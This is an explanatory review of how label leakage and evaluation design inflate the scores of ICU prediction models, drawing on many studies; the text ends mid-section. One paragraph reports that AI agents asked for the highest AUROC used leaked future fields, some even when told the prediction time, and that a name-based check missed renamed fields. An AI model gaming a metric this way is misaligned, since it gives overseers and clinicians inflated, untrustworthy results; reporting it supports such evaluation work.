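The event time is when something happened to the patient, and the filing time is when the entry reached the system. Albu and colleagues describe gaps between the two. A nurse may enter a wound check at 10:13 and give 08:20 as the time of the visit. A positive culture often reaches the laboratory system more than a day after the nurse took the blood. Staff may enter the same procedure code straight after the procedure in some cases and after the patient has left in others.

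If many entries fall exactly on the hour, the software may have filled in a planned time. In one example, a nurse completes a task at 09:12 and records it at 11:31, but the database shows 08:00.

Albu and colleagues recommend filing times for inputs and event times for outcomes. When a blood test is used to identify an outcome such as kidney injury, the relevant time is when the nurse took the sample, because that is when the kidneys were failing. When the same test is an input, the relevant time is when the result came back. A 45-minute timing error probably makes little difference to an average over two days, but it could matter a great deal to a model that runs every hour.

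Some entries have no usable time. The cautious solution is to place them at the end of the period they belong to, so diagnosis codes go at the end of the admission and a drug order with only a date goes at the end of that day. A less cautious team might place these drug orders at noon if doctors at that hospital write nearly all of them in the morning.

Corrections are harder to handle because most systems do not keep every earlier version of an entry. In the table, the database holds the correct weight of 71 kg, but the model would have received 17 kg on Wednesday morning. A model trained on corrected records may therefore do worse on live data, which includes mistakes that nobody has fixed yet.

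Programming errors can also cause leaks, for example when a script mishandles time zones or joins two tables without checking the dates. Albu and colleagues suggest a replay test, in which the team prepares the inputs once from the complete record and once by feeding in the data step by step up to each prediction time. The two sets of inputs should be identical. The test depends on the stored filing times being accurate. A surprisingly important input can also be a sign of a leak. For example, if a history of bloodstream infection is the best predictor of bloodstream infection in the current stay, that history may include data from the current stay.

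### Diagnosis codes

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, measured how well a model can predict death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone. They used 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients in MIMIC-IV, and 2.0% of the admissions ended in death. They gave three types of model only the codes from the same admission, leaving out vital signs, laboratory values and drugs.

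The AUROC on unseen patients was 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.973 for gradient boosting and 0.971 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Published models that used far more of the record scored lower.

The reason can be seen in the most important codes. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by 220, brain death by 113 and palliative care by 98. The largest figure, 390, was for bleeding around the brain with deep coma, but it is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 29 to 5,284). Do-not-resuscitate status ranked first in the gradient boosting model and second in the random forest, behind palliative care.

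For the patient with pneumonia, the palliative care code would let the model use a decision in its Wednesday prediction that doctors and family did not make until Thursday.

Even codes for minor problems can carry information about the outcome. The code for a superficial injury of the cornea was the 17th most important in the gradient boosting model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians tend to document such problems when a patient is stable, so the code may indicate a low risk of death.

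The experiment shows how well the codes predict death, but not how much they would improve a model that already has vital signs and laboratory results. It also included many patients who were never in intensive care and were unlikely to die, which makes a high AUROC easier to reach.

Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, starting with those cited most per year. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 (40%) used diagnosis codes as inputs, which the documentation of both databases warns against. The reviewers did not retrain the 37 models without the codes, so they can't tell how much each score would fall. They suspect that the problem is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, where documentation is often worse, but they have no evidence for this.

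Doctors know some diagnoses from the start. A broken leg or a burn is clear on arrival, and diabetes may have been in the patient's record for years. Ramadan and colleagues say that researchers can safely treat chronic conditions carried over from earlier visits as known. But the codes in MIMIC have no times, so a researcher cannot separate the early diagnoses from the late ones. The codes also reflect what clinicians thought, as well as what was wrong with the patient.

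Many hospitals mark whether a condition was present on admission, but under the US Medicare agency's rules, coders add this mark after they have assigned the diagnosis codes, so it also comes late. The mark may correctly describe the patient's condition on Monday, but the field would still be empty when a model runs on Wednesday.

Ramadan and colleagues suggest using codes from earlier admissions, as long as nobody has since changed them in a dispute with an insurer, or a list of the patient's problems with a time for each entry. MIMIC has no such list. They also want researchers to report where each type of input comes from and when it becomes available.

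In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) used this approach for a model that generates possible continuations of an ICU stay. Their inputs include diagnoses already on the patient's problem list before admission. They place the codes for the current admission at the time of discharge, so the model can't use them earlier.

### Length of stay and late test results

Total length of stay can also leak later information, because nobody knows it until the patient leaves. An earlier version of the model by Uddin and colleagues used it as an input. For the man with pneumonia, the value of 91 hours would reveal on Wednesday that his ICU stay would end on Friday.

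*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured what such fields add by training the same model with and without them. In its MIMIC-IV test of 430,731 admissions, the model predicted death in hospital from the data available 24 hours after admission. Adding length of stay, procedures and laboratory results from the whole stay raised the AUROC by only 0.07, but raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects the positive predictive value, by 0.38. Some of this gain may be legitimate, because the added procedures include those from the first day.

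The AUROC changes so little because death is rare in these data. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients die, and a model flags 14 of them along with 49 survivors. Then 22% of its alerts are correct. If a leaked field reduces the false alerts to 10, 58% are correct. But the AUROC is calculated using all 980 survivors, most of whom already had low scores. A team that looks only at the AUROC could therefore miss a serious leak.

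Bao and colleagues found the same pattern in 1.79 million admissions to 12 Chinese hospitals. One model's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.28 with leaked fields and 0.14 without them. The study counted diagnoses marked as present on admission as valid inputs, so the lower figure may still be too high if coders in these hospitals also add that mark after discharge.

Automatic methods for choosing inputs make leaks more likely, because a leaked field improves the score that the method maximises. In an artificial dataset modelled on Chinese hospital records, a simple procedure that adds one input at a time chose every leaking field in all ten runs. It did so whether it was maximising the AUROC or the area under the precision-recall curve.

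AI agents that build models can make the same mistake. When Bao and colleagues asked agents based on GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for the highest AUROC without giving a prediction time, each used leaked fields in all ten runs. Neither did so in any of ten runs when the instructions said that the prediction is made at admission. Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the leaked fields with or without that instruction. Some older models used leaked fields even with the instruction. One from DeepSeek did so in nine of ten runs, and GPT-4o did so in four.

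Searching for suspicious field names is a poor way to detect leaks. One such filter caught the leak in all ten runs under the original names, but in none after Bao and colleagues renamed the fields. A check that traced each input back to its source columns caught the leak in all ten runs, although it would fail if someone gave it a false source.

### Information that arrives in time but still leaks

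The usual advice, sometimes called the "no time machine rule", is to ban all data from after the prediction time. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that this is not enough and that teams should also consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions. It uses real clinical models to show that some leakage is appropriate and some is not. On this view, whether an input is acceptable depends partly on how the hospital will use the model. The patient with pneumonia roughly illustrates what the three terms can mean in practice.

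Cadence is when and how often the model runs. A model that runs every hour receives Thursday's comfort-care order that afternoon, about twelve hours before the patient dies, whereas a model that runs only once, at 08:00 on Wednesday, never receives it. The hourly model's last dozen or so predictions will be right without using future data, and they will raise its average score, although staff already know that the patient is dying. Albu and colleagues make the same point about predictions of death made when staff disconnect a ventilator after the family has agreed to stop treatment. They suggest that the first contact with palliative care could count as the outcome for a mortality model, so that later predictions don't add to the score.

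Perspective is the point of view from which someone uses the prediction. A hospital comparing last year's deaths with the number expected can use discharge codes, because every patient has already left. A doctor applying the same formula to a patient still in intensive care can't, because that patient's discharge codes haven't been assigned yet.

Applicability concerns the patients and decisions the model is for. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the example of antibiotics for sepsis. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 06:00, and the patient meets the formal definition at 10:00. A model that runs at 08:00 can use the order, since it is already in the system. If the model is meant to find sepsis that nobody has noticed, its prediction is useless, because the doctor who ordered the antibiotics already suspects it. The same input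 may be fine in a model that estimates the risk of death among patients already receiving treatment.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) treats late information and traces of clinical judgement as separate problems. A team can keep out late information by saving exactly what was visible when the model ran. The saved data will still include any signs of a doctor's concern that were already visible, such as an unplanned blood test or a request for a specialist.

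### Words in clinical notes

Clinical notes have both problems. Staff may write or edit them after their recorded timestamps, and even a note written on time may state what the doctor expects to happen.

In *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) studied this in patients who had planned spine surgery at one academic hospital. Predicting these patients' discharge raises the same difficulty, although they were not in intensive care. The models predicted whether a patient would go home the day after surgery. They used 627 inputs from structured fields, such as laboratory values and procedure codes, and 10,000 words and word pairs from clinical notes.

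Cho and colleagues trained a language model on the notes and estimated how much each word contributed to its predictions. The most important words included "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc". They then replaced the most influential discharge-related words with a neutral marker and retrained the prediction models.

Before the masking, the best model had a recall (sensitivity) of 0.82. After the masking, its recall was 0, so it flagged none of the patients who went home the next day. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better), improved from 0.09 to 0.02. Cho and colleagues conclude that masking made the model more cautious and its probabilities more accurate.

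This comparison has a problem, because the share of patients who went home the next day seems to differ between the two sets of results. Before the masking, 70 of the 313 patients in the validation data (22%) went home the next day. After the masking, the model predicted that nobody would, and this was correct for 96% of patients, so only about 4% went home. The same prediction would have been correct for 78% of the original patients.

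The Brier score falls when an event becomes rarer, even if the model predicts no better. A forecast that gives every patient the average chance of going home scores 0.17 if 22% of patients go home and 0.04 if 4% do. The model scored about half of this baseline both before and after masking, so there is little sign that its probabilities improved.

The fall in recall may have the same cause. The model flags a patient only if the predicted probability is above 50%, which happens less often when the event is rare. It ranked patients about equally well before and after (AUROC 0.92 and 0.91). The starting recall of 0.82 is also uncertain, because the counts in the text (51 of 70) give 0.73.

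A comparison of models that used only the notes is probably a better guide. Masking lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.85 and recall from 0.68 to 0.57, but raised the positive predictive value from 0.61 to 0.66. A second paper from the group, *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026), reports the same figures and adds that only the training notes were masked. The test notes still contained the discharge words, but the retrained model had not learned to rely on them. This suggests that the words helped the model, but it could predict fairly well without them.

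A model that used only structured fields did better still, with an AUROC of 0.95. It may still have leakage, because procedure codes were among its most important inputs and staff sometimes enter or revise these codes after discharge. The risk may be smaller in planned surgery, since the surgeon knows in advance which operation the patient will have.

It is also debatable whether the masked words were leaks. The second paper gives the example "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled". If a surgeon writes this on the day of the operation, a model can validly use it that evening. The surgeon would learn nothing new from the prediction, but a bed manager who never reads the notes could benefit from it. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that some of the masked words reflect legitimate planning. They did not test masking the same number of random words, so some of the change may come from the masking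 itself.

The choice of notes raises a further doubt because it depended on when patients went home. Cho and colleagues kept only notes from the day of surgery for patients who went home the next day. For everyone else, they removed notes from the day before discharge onwards. A patient who left on the fifth day after surgery could therefore contribute notes from the first three days after it, and a phrase such as "second day after surgery" would show that this patient had not gone home the next day. Nobody knows on the evening of the operation which rule applies to which patient, so this is a form of outcome-dependent window, and masking discharge words does not fix it.

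### When the note times are wrong

Incorrect timestamps do not always change a model's measured performance much. Lyu and colleagues found that 10.15% of the notes in their ICU records had timestamps earlier than the notes' creation. They moved every note to the time when staff filed its first version, then retrained a conventional model that predicts a range of ICU events 24 hours after admission. The mean AUROC across 44 prediction tasks fell from 0.8444 to 0.8434, about as much as it varies between training runs of the same model. Across all 47 tasks they examined, the AUROC fell in 24, rose in 21 and stayed the same in two.

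Lyu and colleagues therefore kept the original times. Their inputs included each note's type, such as "progress note", but not its text. The result suggests that a model's predictions improve little when its inputs show too early that a note exists. It is much weaker evidence about models that use the text, because a doctor who finishes a morning note in the afternoon may include what happened in between.

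## How can the choice of time window and patients inflate the score?

A score can be too high even when every input was correctly timestamped and available when the model ran. With stored data, the researcher chooses when the model runs, often already knowing how each stay ended.

Suppose a team wants to test predictions made 24 hours before death. The patient with pneumonia died at 03:00 on Friday, so the team cuts his record at 03:00 on Thursday, twelve hours before the comfort-care decision. But staff could not have known to run the model then, because they didn't know he would die 24 hours later. This is an outcome-dependent window, which the researcher places by counting back from the outcome. Survivors have no time of death, so teams often count back from their discharge instead.

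### Counting back from death or discharge

Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, measured how the choice of time window affects the score, using 49,909 adult admissions in MIMIC-III, of which 5,244 ended in death. Their simple linear model used summaries of the last 12 hours of data. When they took both the training and the test data 24 hours before death or discharge, the AUROC was 0.963. The same model did significantly worse on data taken 12 hours after admission, a time that staff can identify for every patient.

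They then ran models once a day through the stay, starting 12 hours after admission, as a hospital might. On this test, a model trained at times counted forward from admission reached 0.882, and one trained at times counted back from the outcome reached 0.831. Counting back had therefore produced a worse model as well as a test that inflated the score. The drop from 0.963 to 0.882 doesn't measure the inflation alone, though, because the first test used one prediction per admission and the second used each patient's highest score over the stay.

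Patients who will go home tomorrow are mostly breathing on their own with stable blood pressure, while many of those who will die tomorrow have failing organs and need more support each hour. Almost any model can separate these two groups. Prediction is harder for patients who are very ill on the second day and could still either recover or die. A test that sets its time window by counting back from the outcome includes most of these patients only after their course has become clear.

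Counting back can also favour a type of model that performs poorly in regular use. In *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021) predicted sepsis on general hospital wards with five algorithms. The best AUROC was 0.906 when they counted back from the onset of sepsis and 0.756 when the model ran at regular intervals. The algorithm that scored 0.906, which averages many randomised decision trees, scored 0.566 at regular intervals, the lowest of the five.

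Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, used childbirth as an extreme example of this bias. They trained models on insurance records from three months before delivery, when the women were about six months pregnant. The models did well on other records from the same point in pregnancy but failed when used in January to predict who would give birth that year, because many of the women who would deliver in the autumn were not yet pregnant or had only just conceived. A neural network did better than logistic regression on the first test but worse on the second.

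In another version of the error, a team ends each patient's record at the outcome if it occurred and at discharge if it didn't. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* points out that the time since admission then reveals the label, as do events that usually come shortly before discharge, such as weaning from a ventilator.

Readers can't always tell which design a study used. Ganatra, Shamim and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, reviewed ten studies and found that one of the three general mortality models had no defined prediction time or horizon.

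### How the score changes before the end of the stay

In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026) trained mortality models on the last 48 hours of each ICU stay, then moved the window back by 6 to 72 hours without retraining.

| Database | AUROC at the end of the stay | 6 hours earlier | 72 hours earlier |
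|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 0.965 | 0.938 | 0.789 |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | 0.974 | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| eICU | 0.955 | 0.920 | 0.768 |
| HiRID | 0.986 | 0.910 | 0.729 |

Some of the decline has other causes. Only long stays have a window 72 hours before the end, so the MIMIC-IV test shrank from 6,232 stays to 2,183. The models were also trained only on final windows, and training them for earlier prediction would probably improve their results. But even the earlier windows are set by counting back from the outcome, so a hospital could not reproduce them at the bedside.

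Patients who eventually died had high scores from the earliest windows, and their average score stayed roughly flat for the next one to two weeks. Survivors' scores fell as they recovered. The AUROC therefore rose towards the end of the stay largely because the model identified patients who were about to leave, and much less because it detected approaching death. Pardo and colleagues conclude that the score works as a measure of severity, but that the results do not support using it as an early warning.

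### Using the whole stay

A team can make the test even easier by giving the model everything up to the end of the stay. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) compared predictions of death in hospital using the first 48 hours with predictions using the whole stay. They based these predictions on the internal activity of a neural network that reads a record as a sequence of events. They used the activity both unchanged ("dense") and after a sparse autoencoder broke it down into features that people may find easier to interpret ("sparse").

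| Database | Form | AUROC, first 48 hours | AUROC, whole stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | Sparse | 0.836 | 0.997 |
| MIMIC-IV | Dense | 0.914 | 0.975 |
| eICU | Sparse | 0.871 | 0.998 |
| eICU | Dense | 0.880 | 0.967 |

The study also names a 24-hour window, but its results table has no figures for it. The sparse form performs better than the alternative on both databases with the whole stay and worse on both with 48 hours, so which method looks better depends on the window.

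Sainsbury and colleagues mark the whole-stay results as contaminated, because the end of a record can include comfort-care orders and the withdrawal of treatment. There may also be a simpler leak, because the event sequences appear to include a marker for death. They mention removing this marker from a baseline that only counts events, but not from the two forms in the table. With data from the whole stay, the baseline's score rose from 0.864 to 0.945 on MIMIC-IV and from 0.827 to 0.855 on eICU. It gained less than the sparse form, but slightly more than the dense form on MIMIC-IV.

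The 48-hour figures could be somewhat high too. The methods describe cutting each record at hour 48 but don't mention excluding patients who had died or left by then. If a patient died at hour 30, the first 48 hours cover the whole stay, including the death.

### Who is still there at hour 48

The standard benchmark avoids this problem by including only patients who are still in the ICU at hour 48. Uddin and colleagues applied that rule to the first ICU stays of adults in MIMIC-IV and counted the patients it excluded.

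| What happened by hour 48 | First ICU stays |
|---|---|
| Still in the ICU (included) | 31,142 |
| Died in the ICU | 1,994 |
| Left the ICU and died later in hospital | 926 |
| Left the ICU and survived to hospital discharge | 31,292 |
| Missing data | 12 |
| Total | 65,366 |

The rule excludes 34,224 stays, just over half. Of the included patients, 13.4%, or about 4,170, died in hospital. The excluded patients account for 2,920 deaths, about 41% of all the hospital deaths in the table. The 926 patients who left intensive care within two days and then died in hospital are also missing, and some of them are probably the patients a discharge model is most needed to identify.

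The result applies only to patients still in the unit at 48 hours, so it doesn't show how well the model would work an hour after admission. Testing only these patients is fair, because staff at hour 48 can see who is still there. It may also lower the AUROC, since it excludes thousands of patients who recovered quickly and were probably easy to classify. A model tested on everyone could therefore score higher than a better model tested only on patients who stayed 48 hours.

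### The gap before the outcome counts

If a team leaves a six-hour gap between the prediction and the start of the horizon, a model that runs at hour 48 predicts only outcomes from hour 54 onwards. The team then has to decide what to do with patients who die or leave during the gap.

*DISCERN* (2026) uses 48 hours of data and a six-hour gap to predict death in hospital, and includes only ICU stays of 54 to 240 hours. A hospital can tell at hour 48 whether a patient has 48 hours of data, but not whether the patient will still be in the unit six hours later or will leave within ten days of admission. The test therefore excludes a patient who dies at hour 50 and one who stays for three weeks, though a hospital using the model would have to score both. It would be better to score everyone present at hour 48 and report outcomes during the gap separately.

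The length of the horizon also affects the score, and deaths that come sooner are not always easier to predict. *ICare-DT* (2026) tested one forecast of death on 6,951 stays in which the patient was still in the unit after hour 48. The AUROC was 0.726 for any death during the hospital stay (972 deaths). It fell to 0.687 when the test counted only the 324 deaths among patients whose ICU stay ended within the next 48 hours. A likely reason is that the narrower test counted the other 648 deaths as negatives, although many of those patients were probably just as ill at hour 48.

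### Counting by hour or by patient

A model that runs once scores each patient once, while a model that runs every hour scores a patient who stays 30 days 720 times and a patient who stays two days 48 times. If a team pools all the hours, patients with long stays dominate both training and testing. Sherman and colleagues reduced this effect in training by drawing six examples from each patient, which raised the AUROC from 0.882 to 0.900. Training at several points in the stay also mattered, as a model trained only on data from 12 hours after admission reached 0.821 when run throughout the stay.

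Pooling hourly predictions also makes a result look more precise than it is, because one hour of a patient's stay closely resembles the next. Pardo and colleagues had roughly 90 to 229 discharge predictions per stay. They warn that their usual confidence intervals for discharge are too narrow, and for one comparison they recalculated the intervals by resampling whole stays.

The unit of counting also affects how often alerts appear to be right. In *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) applied three counting methods to one hospital early-warning model at the same cut-off. The model predicts death on the ward or an unplanned move to intensive care.

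| What they counted | Alerts | Correct alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged hour, correct if the event came within 12 hours | 406,987 | 28,879 | 7.1% |
| Alerts at hour 4 only, correct if the event came at any later time | 12,591 | 904 | 7.2% |
| Each patient's first alert, correct if the event came at any later time | 61,753 | 8,351 | 13.5% |

The share of correct alerts nearly doubles from the first row to the last, although the model and its cut-off are the same. Part of the difference comes from the 12-hour limit, which applies only to the first row.

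Schuler and colleagues recommend counting first alerts when only stored data are available. Staff would respond to a real alert, so the hours after it would differ from the stored record. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, prefer scoring every hour because this best matches continuous monitoring. The choice should probably depend on the planned use, since counting first alerts suits a system that pages a doctor once, while hourly scoring suits a risk display that staff can check at any time.

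Scoring each patient by the highest prediction of the stay also introduces bias, because a longer stay gives a patient more chances of a high score. Do and colleagues tested this with sepsis models by giving each patient without sepsis an artificial end point, taken from the onset time of a patient with sepsis. This made the two groups' records similar in length and raised the AUROC for the highest score by 0.04 on MIMIC-IV and 0.08 on data from Berlin.

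When they instead scored patients six hours before onset, the same matching lowered the AUROC by 0.14 on MIMIC-IV. Without matching, the test compared patients close to sepsis with patients who were mostly stable and about to leave. Matching made almost no difference to this test in Berlin, so the size of the bias depends on the data.

*Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (2025) scores each patient at one randomly chosen time and matches the time since admission between patients with and without the event. A model then can't do well just by learning that long records belong to healthier patients. But the matching uses the outcome, so the test patients no longer reflect the mix that staff would see. Scoring everyone in the unit at 08:00 each day would preserve that mix.

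### The same patient in training and test data

Many patients return to hospital, so a random split of admissions can put one patient's records in both the training and the test data. The model may then do well on that patient partly because it was trained on the same age, chronic diseases and usual laboratory values. CheXNet, a chest X-ray model, had this overlap at first because its developers split the data by image. They later corrected the split.

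Repeat patients are common in MIMIC-IV. The test set in *Representation Before Training* (2026) has 85,057 hospital stays, and 75.1% of them belong to patients with at least two stays in that set. The study keeps all of a patient's stays on the same side of the split. *Learning Patient Representations from Partial Observations through Reconstruction and Latent Prediction* (2026) and *Predicting Unplanned Readmissions in the Intensive Care Unit* (2023) do the same for ICU stays. Sherman and colleagues split their data by admission and Pardo and colleagues by stay, so some of their patients may be on both sides.

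The best measurements of this effect come from outside intensive care, and their results conflict. *Limits of Predicting Colorectal Cancer PDX Engraftment* predicted whether a patient's tumour would grow after transplantation into mice. The AUROC was 0.684 when the study split the data by transplant attempt, but 0.549 when it kept all of a patient's attempts on the same side of the split. According to the study, the whole difference came from tumours that had attempts on both sides.

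In *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events*, 18 of 217 test notes came from patients who also had notes in the training data. Removing those 18 notes changed the nine models' AUROCs by −0.001 to +0.016, so the overlap had not inflated the scores. Few test notes were affected, and two notes about the same patient can describe quite different events.

When data from the same patient appear in both the training and test sets, how much this inflates an ICU model's score probably depends on the label. Someone who dies in hospital survived every earlier admission, so a model that recognised the patient from those admissions might wrongly predict survival. Two ICU stays within one hospital admission are a greater risk because they share the same in-hospital outcome. Hourly records from a single stay are riskier still, since neighbouring hours have nearly identical inputs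 and usually the same label.

### One model, two scores

An example with six invented patients shows how much the choice of prediction time can matter. A model estimates each patient's risk of dying in the ICU once a day, starting at hour 48. It makes its last estimate for each patient 24 hours before the stay ends.

| Patient | Hour 48 | Hour 72 | Hour 96 | Hour 120 | End of stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
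| A | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 | – | Dies at hour 120 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.70 | Dies at hour 144 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.75 | – | – | Dies at hour 96 |
| D | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.10 | – | Leaves at hour 120 |
| E | 0.25 | 0.05 | – | – | Leaves at hour 96 |
| F | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Leaves at hour 144 |

The first team counts back 24 hours from death or discharge, so it uses the last score in each row. The patients who die have scores of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.75, and the survivors have scores of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10. In all nine pairs of one patient who dies and one who survives, the patient who dies has the higher score, so the AUROC is 1.

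The second team scores everyone at hour 48. Patients A and C each rank above two survivors and B ranks above one, so five of the nine pairs are correct and the AUROC is 0.56. Patient D, who is very ill on the second day and then recovers, has the highest predicted risk of the six. The first team doesn't see this false alarm because D's predicted risk has fallen to 0.10 by the day before discharge.

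## Does the model read the patient's condition or the staff's actions?

Suppose a doctor orders an extra lactate test for the man with pneumonia at 02:00 on Wednesday, hours before the routine morning blood draw. Lactate rises when tissues are short of oxygen. The result is normal and reaches the system at 02:40, so the model can use it at 08:00. The normal result suggests that the patient is doing well, but the doctor's decision to order the test suggests that he isn't, because doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night for patients they aren't worried about.

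A model can learn from both the patient's condition and the staff's actions, and neither is leakage in the strict sense. But if the predicted risk is high mainly because a doctor ordered a test, that doctor learns little from the prediction, just as a doctor who has already ordered antibiotics learns little from a sepsis warning.

The observation pattern is when and how often staff measure something, not the value they measure. Treatment carries similar information. For example, a drug that raises blood pressure predicts death largely because doctors give it to patients whose circulation is failing.

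Sicker patients have more data. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia. Compared with healthy patients (class 1 on a standard fitness scale), those with severe, life-threatening disease (class 4) had laboratory results on five times as many days and drug orders on nearly seven times as many.

How often staff take samples can mislead researchers as well as models. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in critically ill patients' blood sugar that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of the rhythm to staff taking more samples from sicker patients.

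### When the time of a test predicts more than its result

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) measured this effect for 272 types of laboratory test. The study used the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in one year to predict who would be alive three years later.

The first analysis used only whether a patient had had each test, not the result. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having the test was associated with whether patients survived for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others that doctors order at routine check-ups, patients who had the test were more likely to survive.

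The white blood cell count shows how much timing can matter. An abnormal count can indicate infection or leukaemia, among other things.

| White cell count | Timing of the test | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
| Low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| High | 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% |
| Low | At least a year after the previous test | 97.4% |
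| High | At least a year after the previous test | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal test result at 4 am did worse than patients with an abnormal one at 4 pm. The gap is wider when the test is repeated, because doctors rarely repeat it within a day unless they think the patient is ill.

Agniel and colleagues then took 210 tests that patients often had more than once. For each test, they compared a model that used the results with one that used the timing (the hour, the weekday and the time since the previous test). For 36 tests, neither model predicted better than age, sex and race alone. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of the remaining 174 (68%). When the models predicted readmission within 30 days instead, timing was better for 56 of 70 tests (80%).

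These models were deliberately simple and used one type of test at a time, so they don't show how much timing would add to a model with hundreds of inputs. The patients also included people at outpatient clinics. A test at 4 am usually means the patient is in a hospital bed, which explains only part of the difference in survival. In intensive care everyone is in a hospital bed, and staff often take blood for routine tests in the early morning so that the results are ready for the ward round. The hour of a test therefore probably reveals less there, but an extra test between the routine ones may still reveal a lot.

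### Predicting death from the bill

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested how well a model can predict outcomes without any measurements of the patient. The model used hospital charges, which list what staff did and gave, such as a chest X-ray, two troponin tests for heart damage or a dose of aspirin. The charges contain no test results, vital signs or notes.

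Their data covered 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The model received the patient's age, sex and similar details, some facts about the admission, and the charges from the first calendar day, which for a patient who arrived at 23:30 covered only half an hour. They compared the results with the best published figures from another team, whose models used the full record of the first 24 hours at two hospitals.

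| Outcome | AUROC, first-day charges | AUROC, full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of about a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that a model with scores similar to the charges-only scores may be inferring what doctors already believe from what they do. They propose that a model should at least exceed those scores before anyone claims it can guide decisions about individual patients.

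The comparison supports the warning, but it doesn't prove that full-record models depend on doctors' actions. A patient in shock has both abnormal measurements and a long list of orders, so a model could predict the same death from either. Most of the charges-only model's performance came from patient details and facts about the admission, such as whether it was an emergency. Charges also include the type of bed, which would separate intensive care patients from those on ordinary wards, so a charges-only model would probably score lower if every patient were in intensive care.

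The same order can also mean different things for different patients. A model trained only on patients with heart attacks predicted their outcomes better than the general model, although the general model had far more training data. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that a doctor's thinking is easier to infer from an order when the diagnosis is known.

They also describe how such a model could confuse a doctor. A doctor suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test, which comes back normal. The doctor rules the condition out, but the model still predicts a high risk because patients who had that test often did badly. The doctor may then order more tests to find out why the risk is high.

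### What a missing value reveals

If staff never measured a patient's lactate, they probably saw no reason to. Statisticians call this informative missingness, because a missing value is evidence about the patient's condition. Many models receive this information directly, through "measured or not" markers like those in the standard benchmark.

Such a marker can be useful in one hospital and harmful in another. In an invented example, doctors at hospital A measure lactate only when they are worried.

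| Hospital A | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate measured | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Lactate not measured | 700 | 35 | 5% |

A model that uses only whether lactate was measured, not the result, has an AUROC of 0.68 at hospital A. Hospital B has the same kind of patients but measures lactate in all of them on arrival. The model therefore gives all 1,000 patients a 20% risk and predicts 200 deaths, but only 95 occur. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every patient has the same score.

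Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021), in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, trained neural networks with and without such markers on public ICU data. The first two rows below cover patients from one hospital system. For sepsis, they trained the networks on patients from one hospital system and tested them on patients from another.

| Prediction | AUROC without markers | AUROC with markers |
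|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.830 | 0.842 |
| Stay of more than three days | 0.737 | 0.814 |
| Sepsis at any time, from the whole record | 0.889 | 0.907 |
| Sepsis soon, predicted every hour | 0.766 | 0.757 |

The markers improved predictions of length of stay the most. This is probably because staff order fewer tests once they expect a patient to leave soon, so the gaps in testing partly reflect the discharge plan. The markers improved predictions of death only slightly, and the two models' confidence intervals overlap.

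The model in the third row used the whole ICU record, including the tests that staff ordered after sepsis had begun. Singh and colleagues take its result as evidence that the markers carry over between hospitals, but the hourly test is closer to real use. In the hourly test, adding the markers slightly lowered the AUROC. Sepsis was detected earlier, but there were also more false alarms.

The sepsis data came from a 2019 research competition that also tested the entries on data from a third hospital system, which no team had seen. Scores were substantially lower there. According to Singh and colleagues, the drop was larger for entries that used elaborate versions of the markers than for entries that used simple markers or none.

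### Do observation patterns carry over to other hospitals?

The most detailed test for ICU deaths is by Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, published in October. It predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care and adds information in layers, so that each model has all the inputs of the one before:

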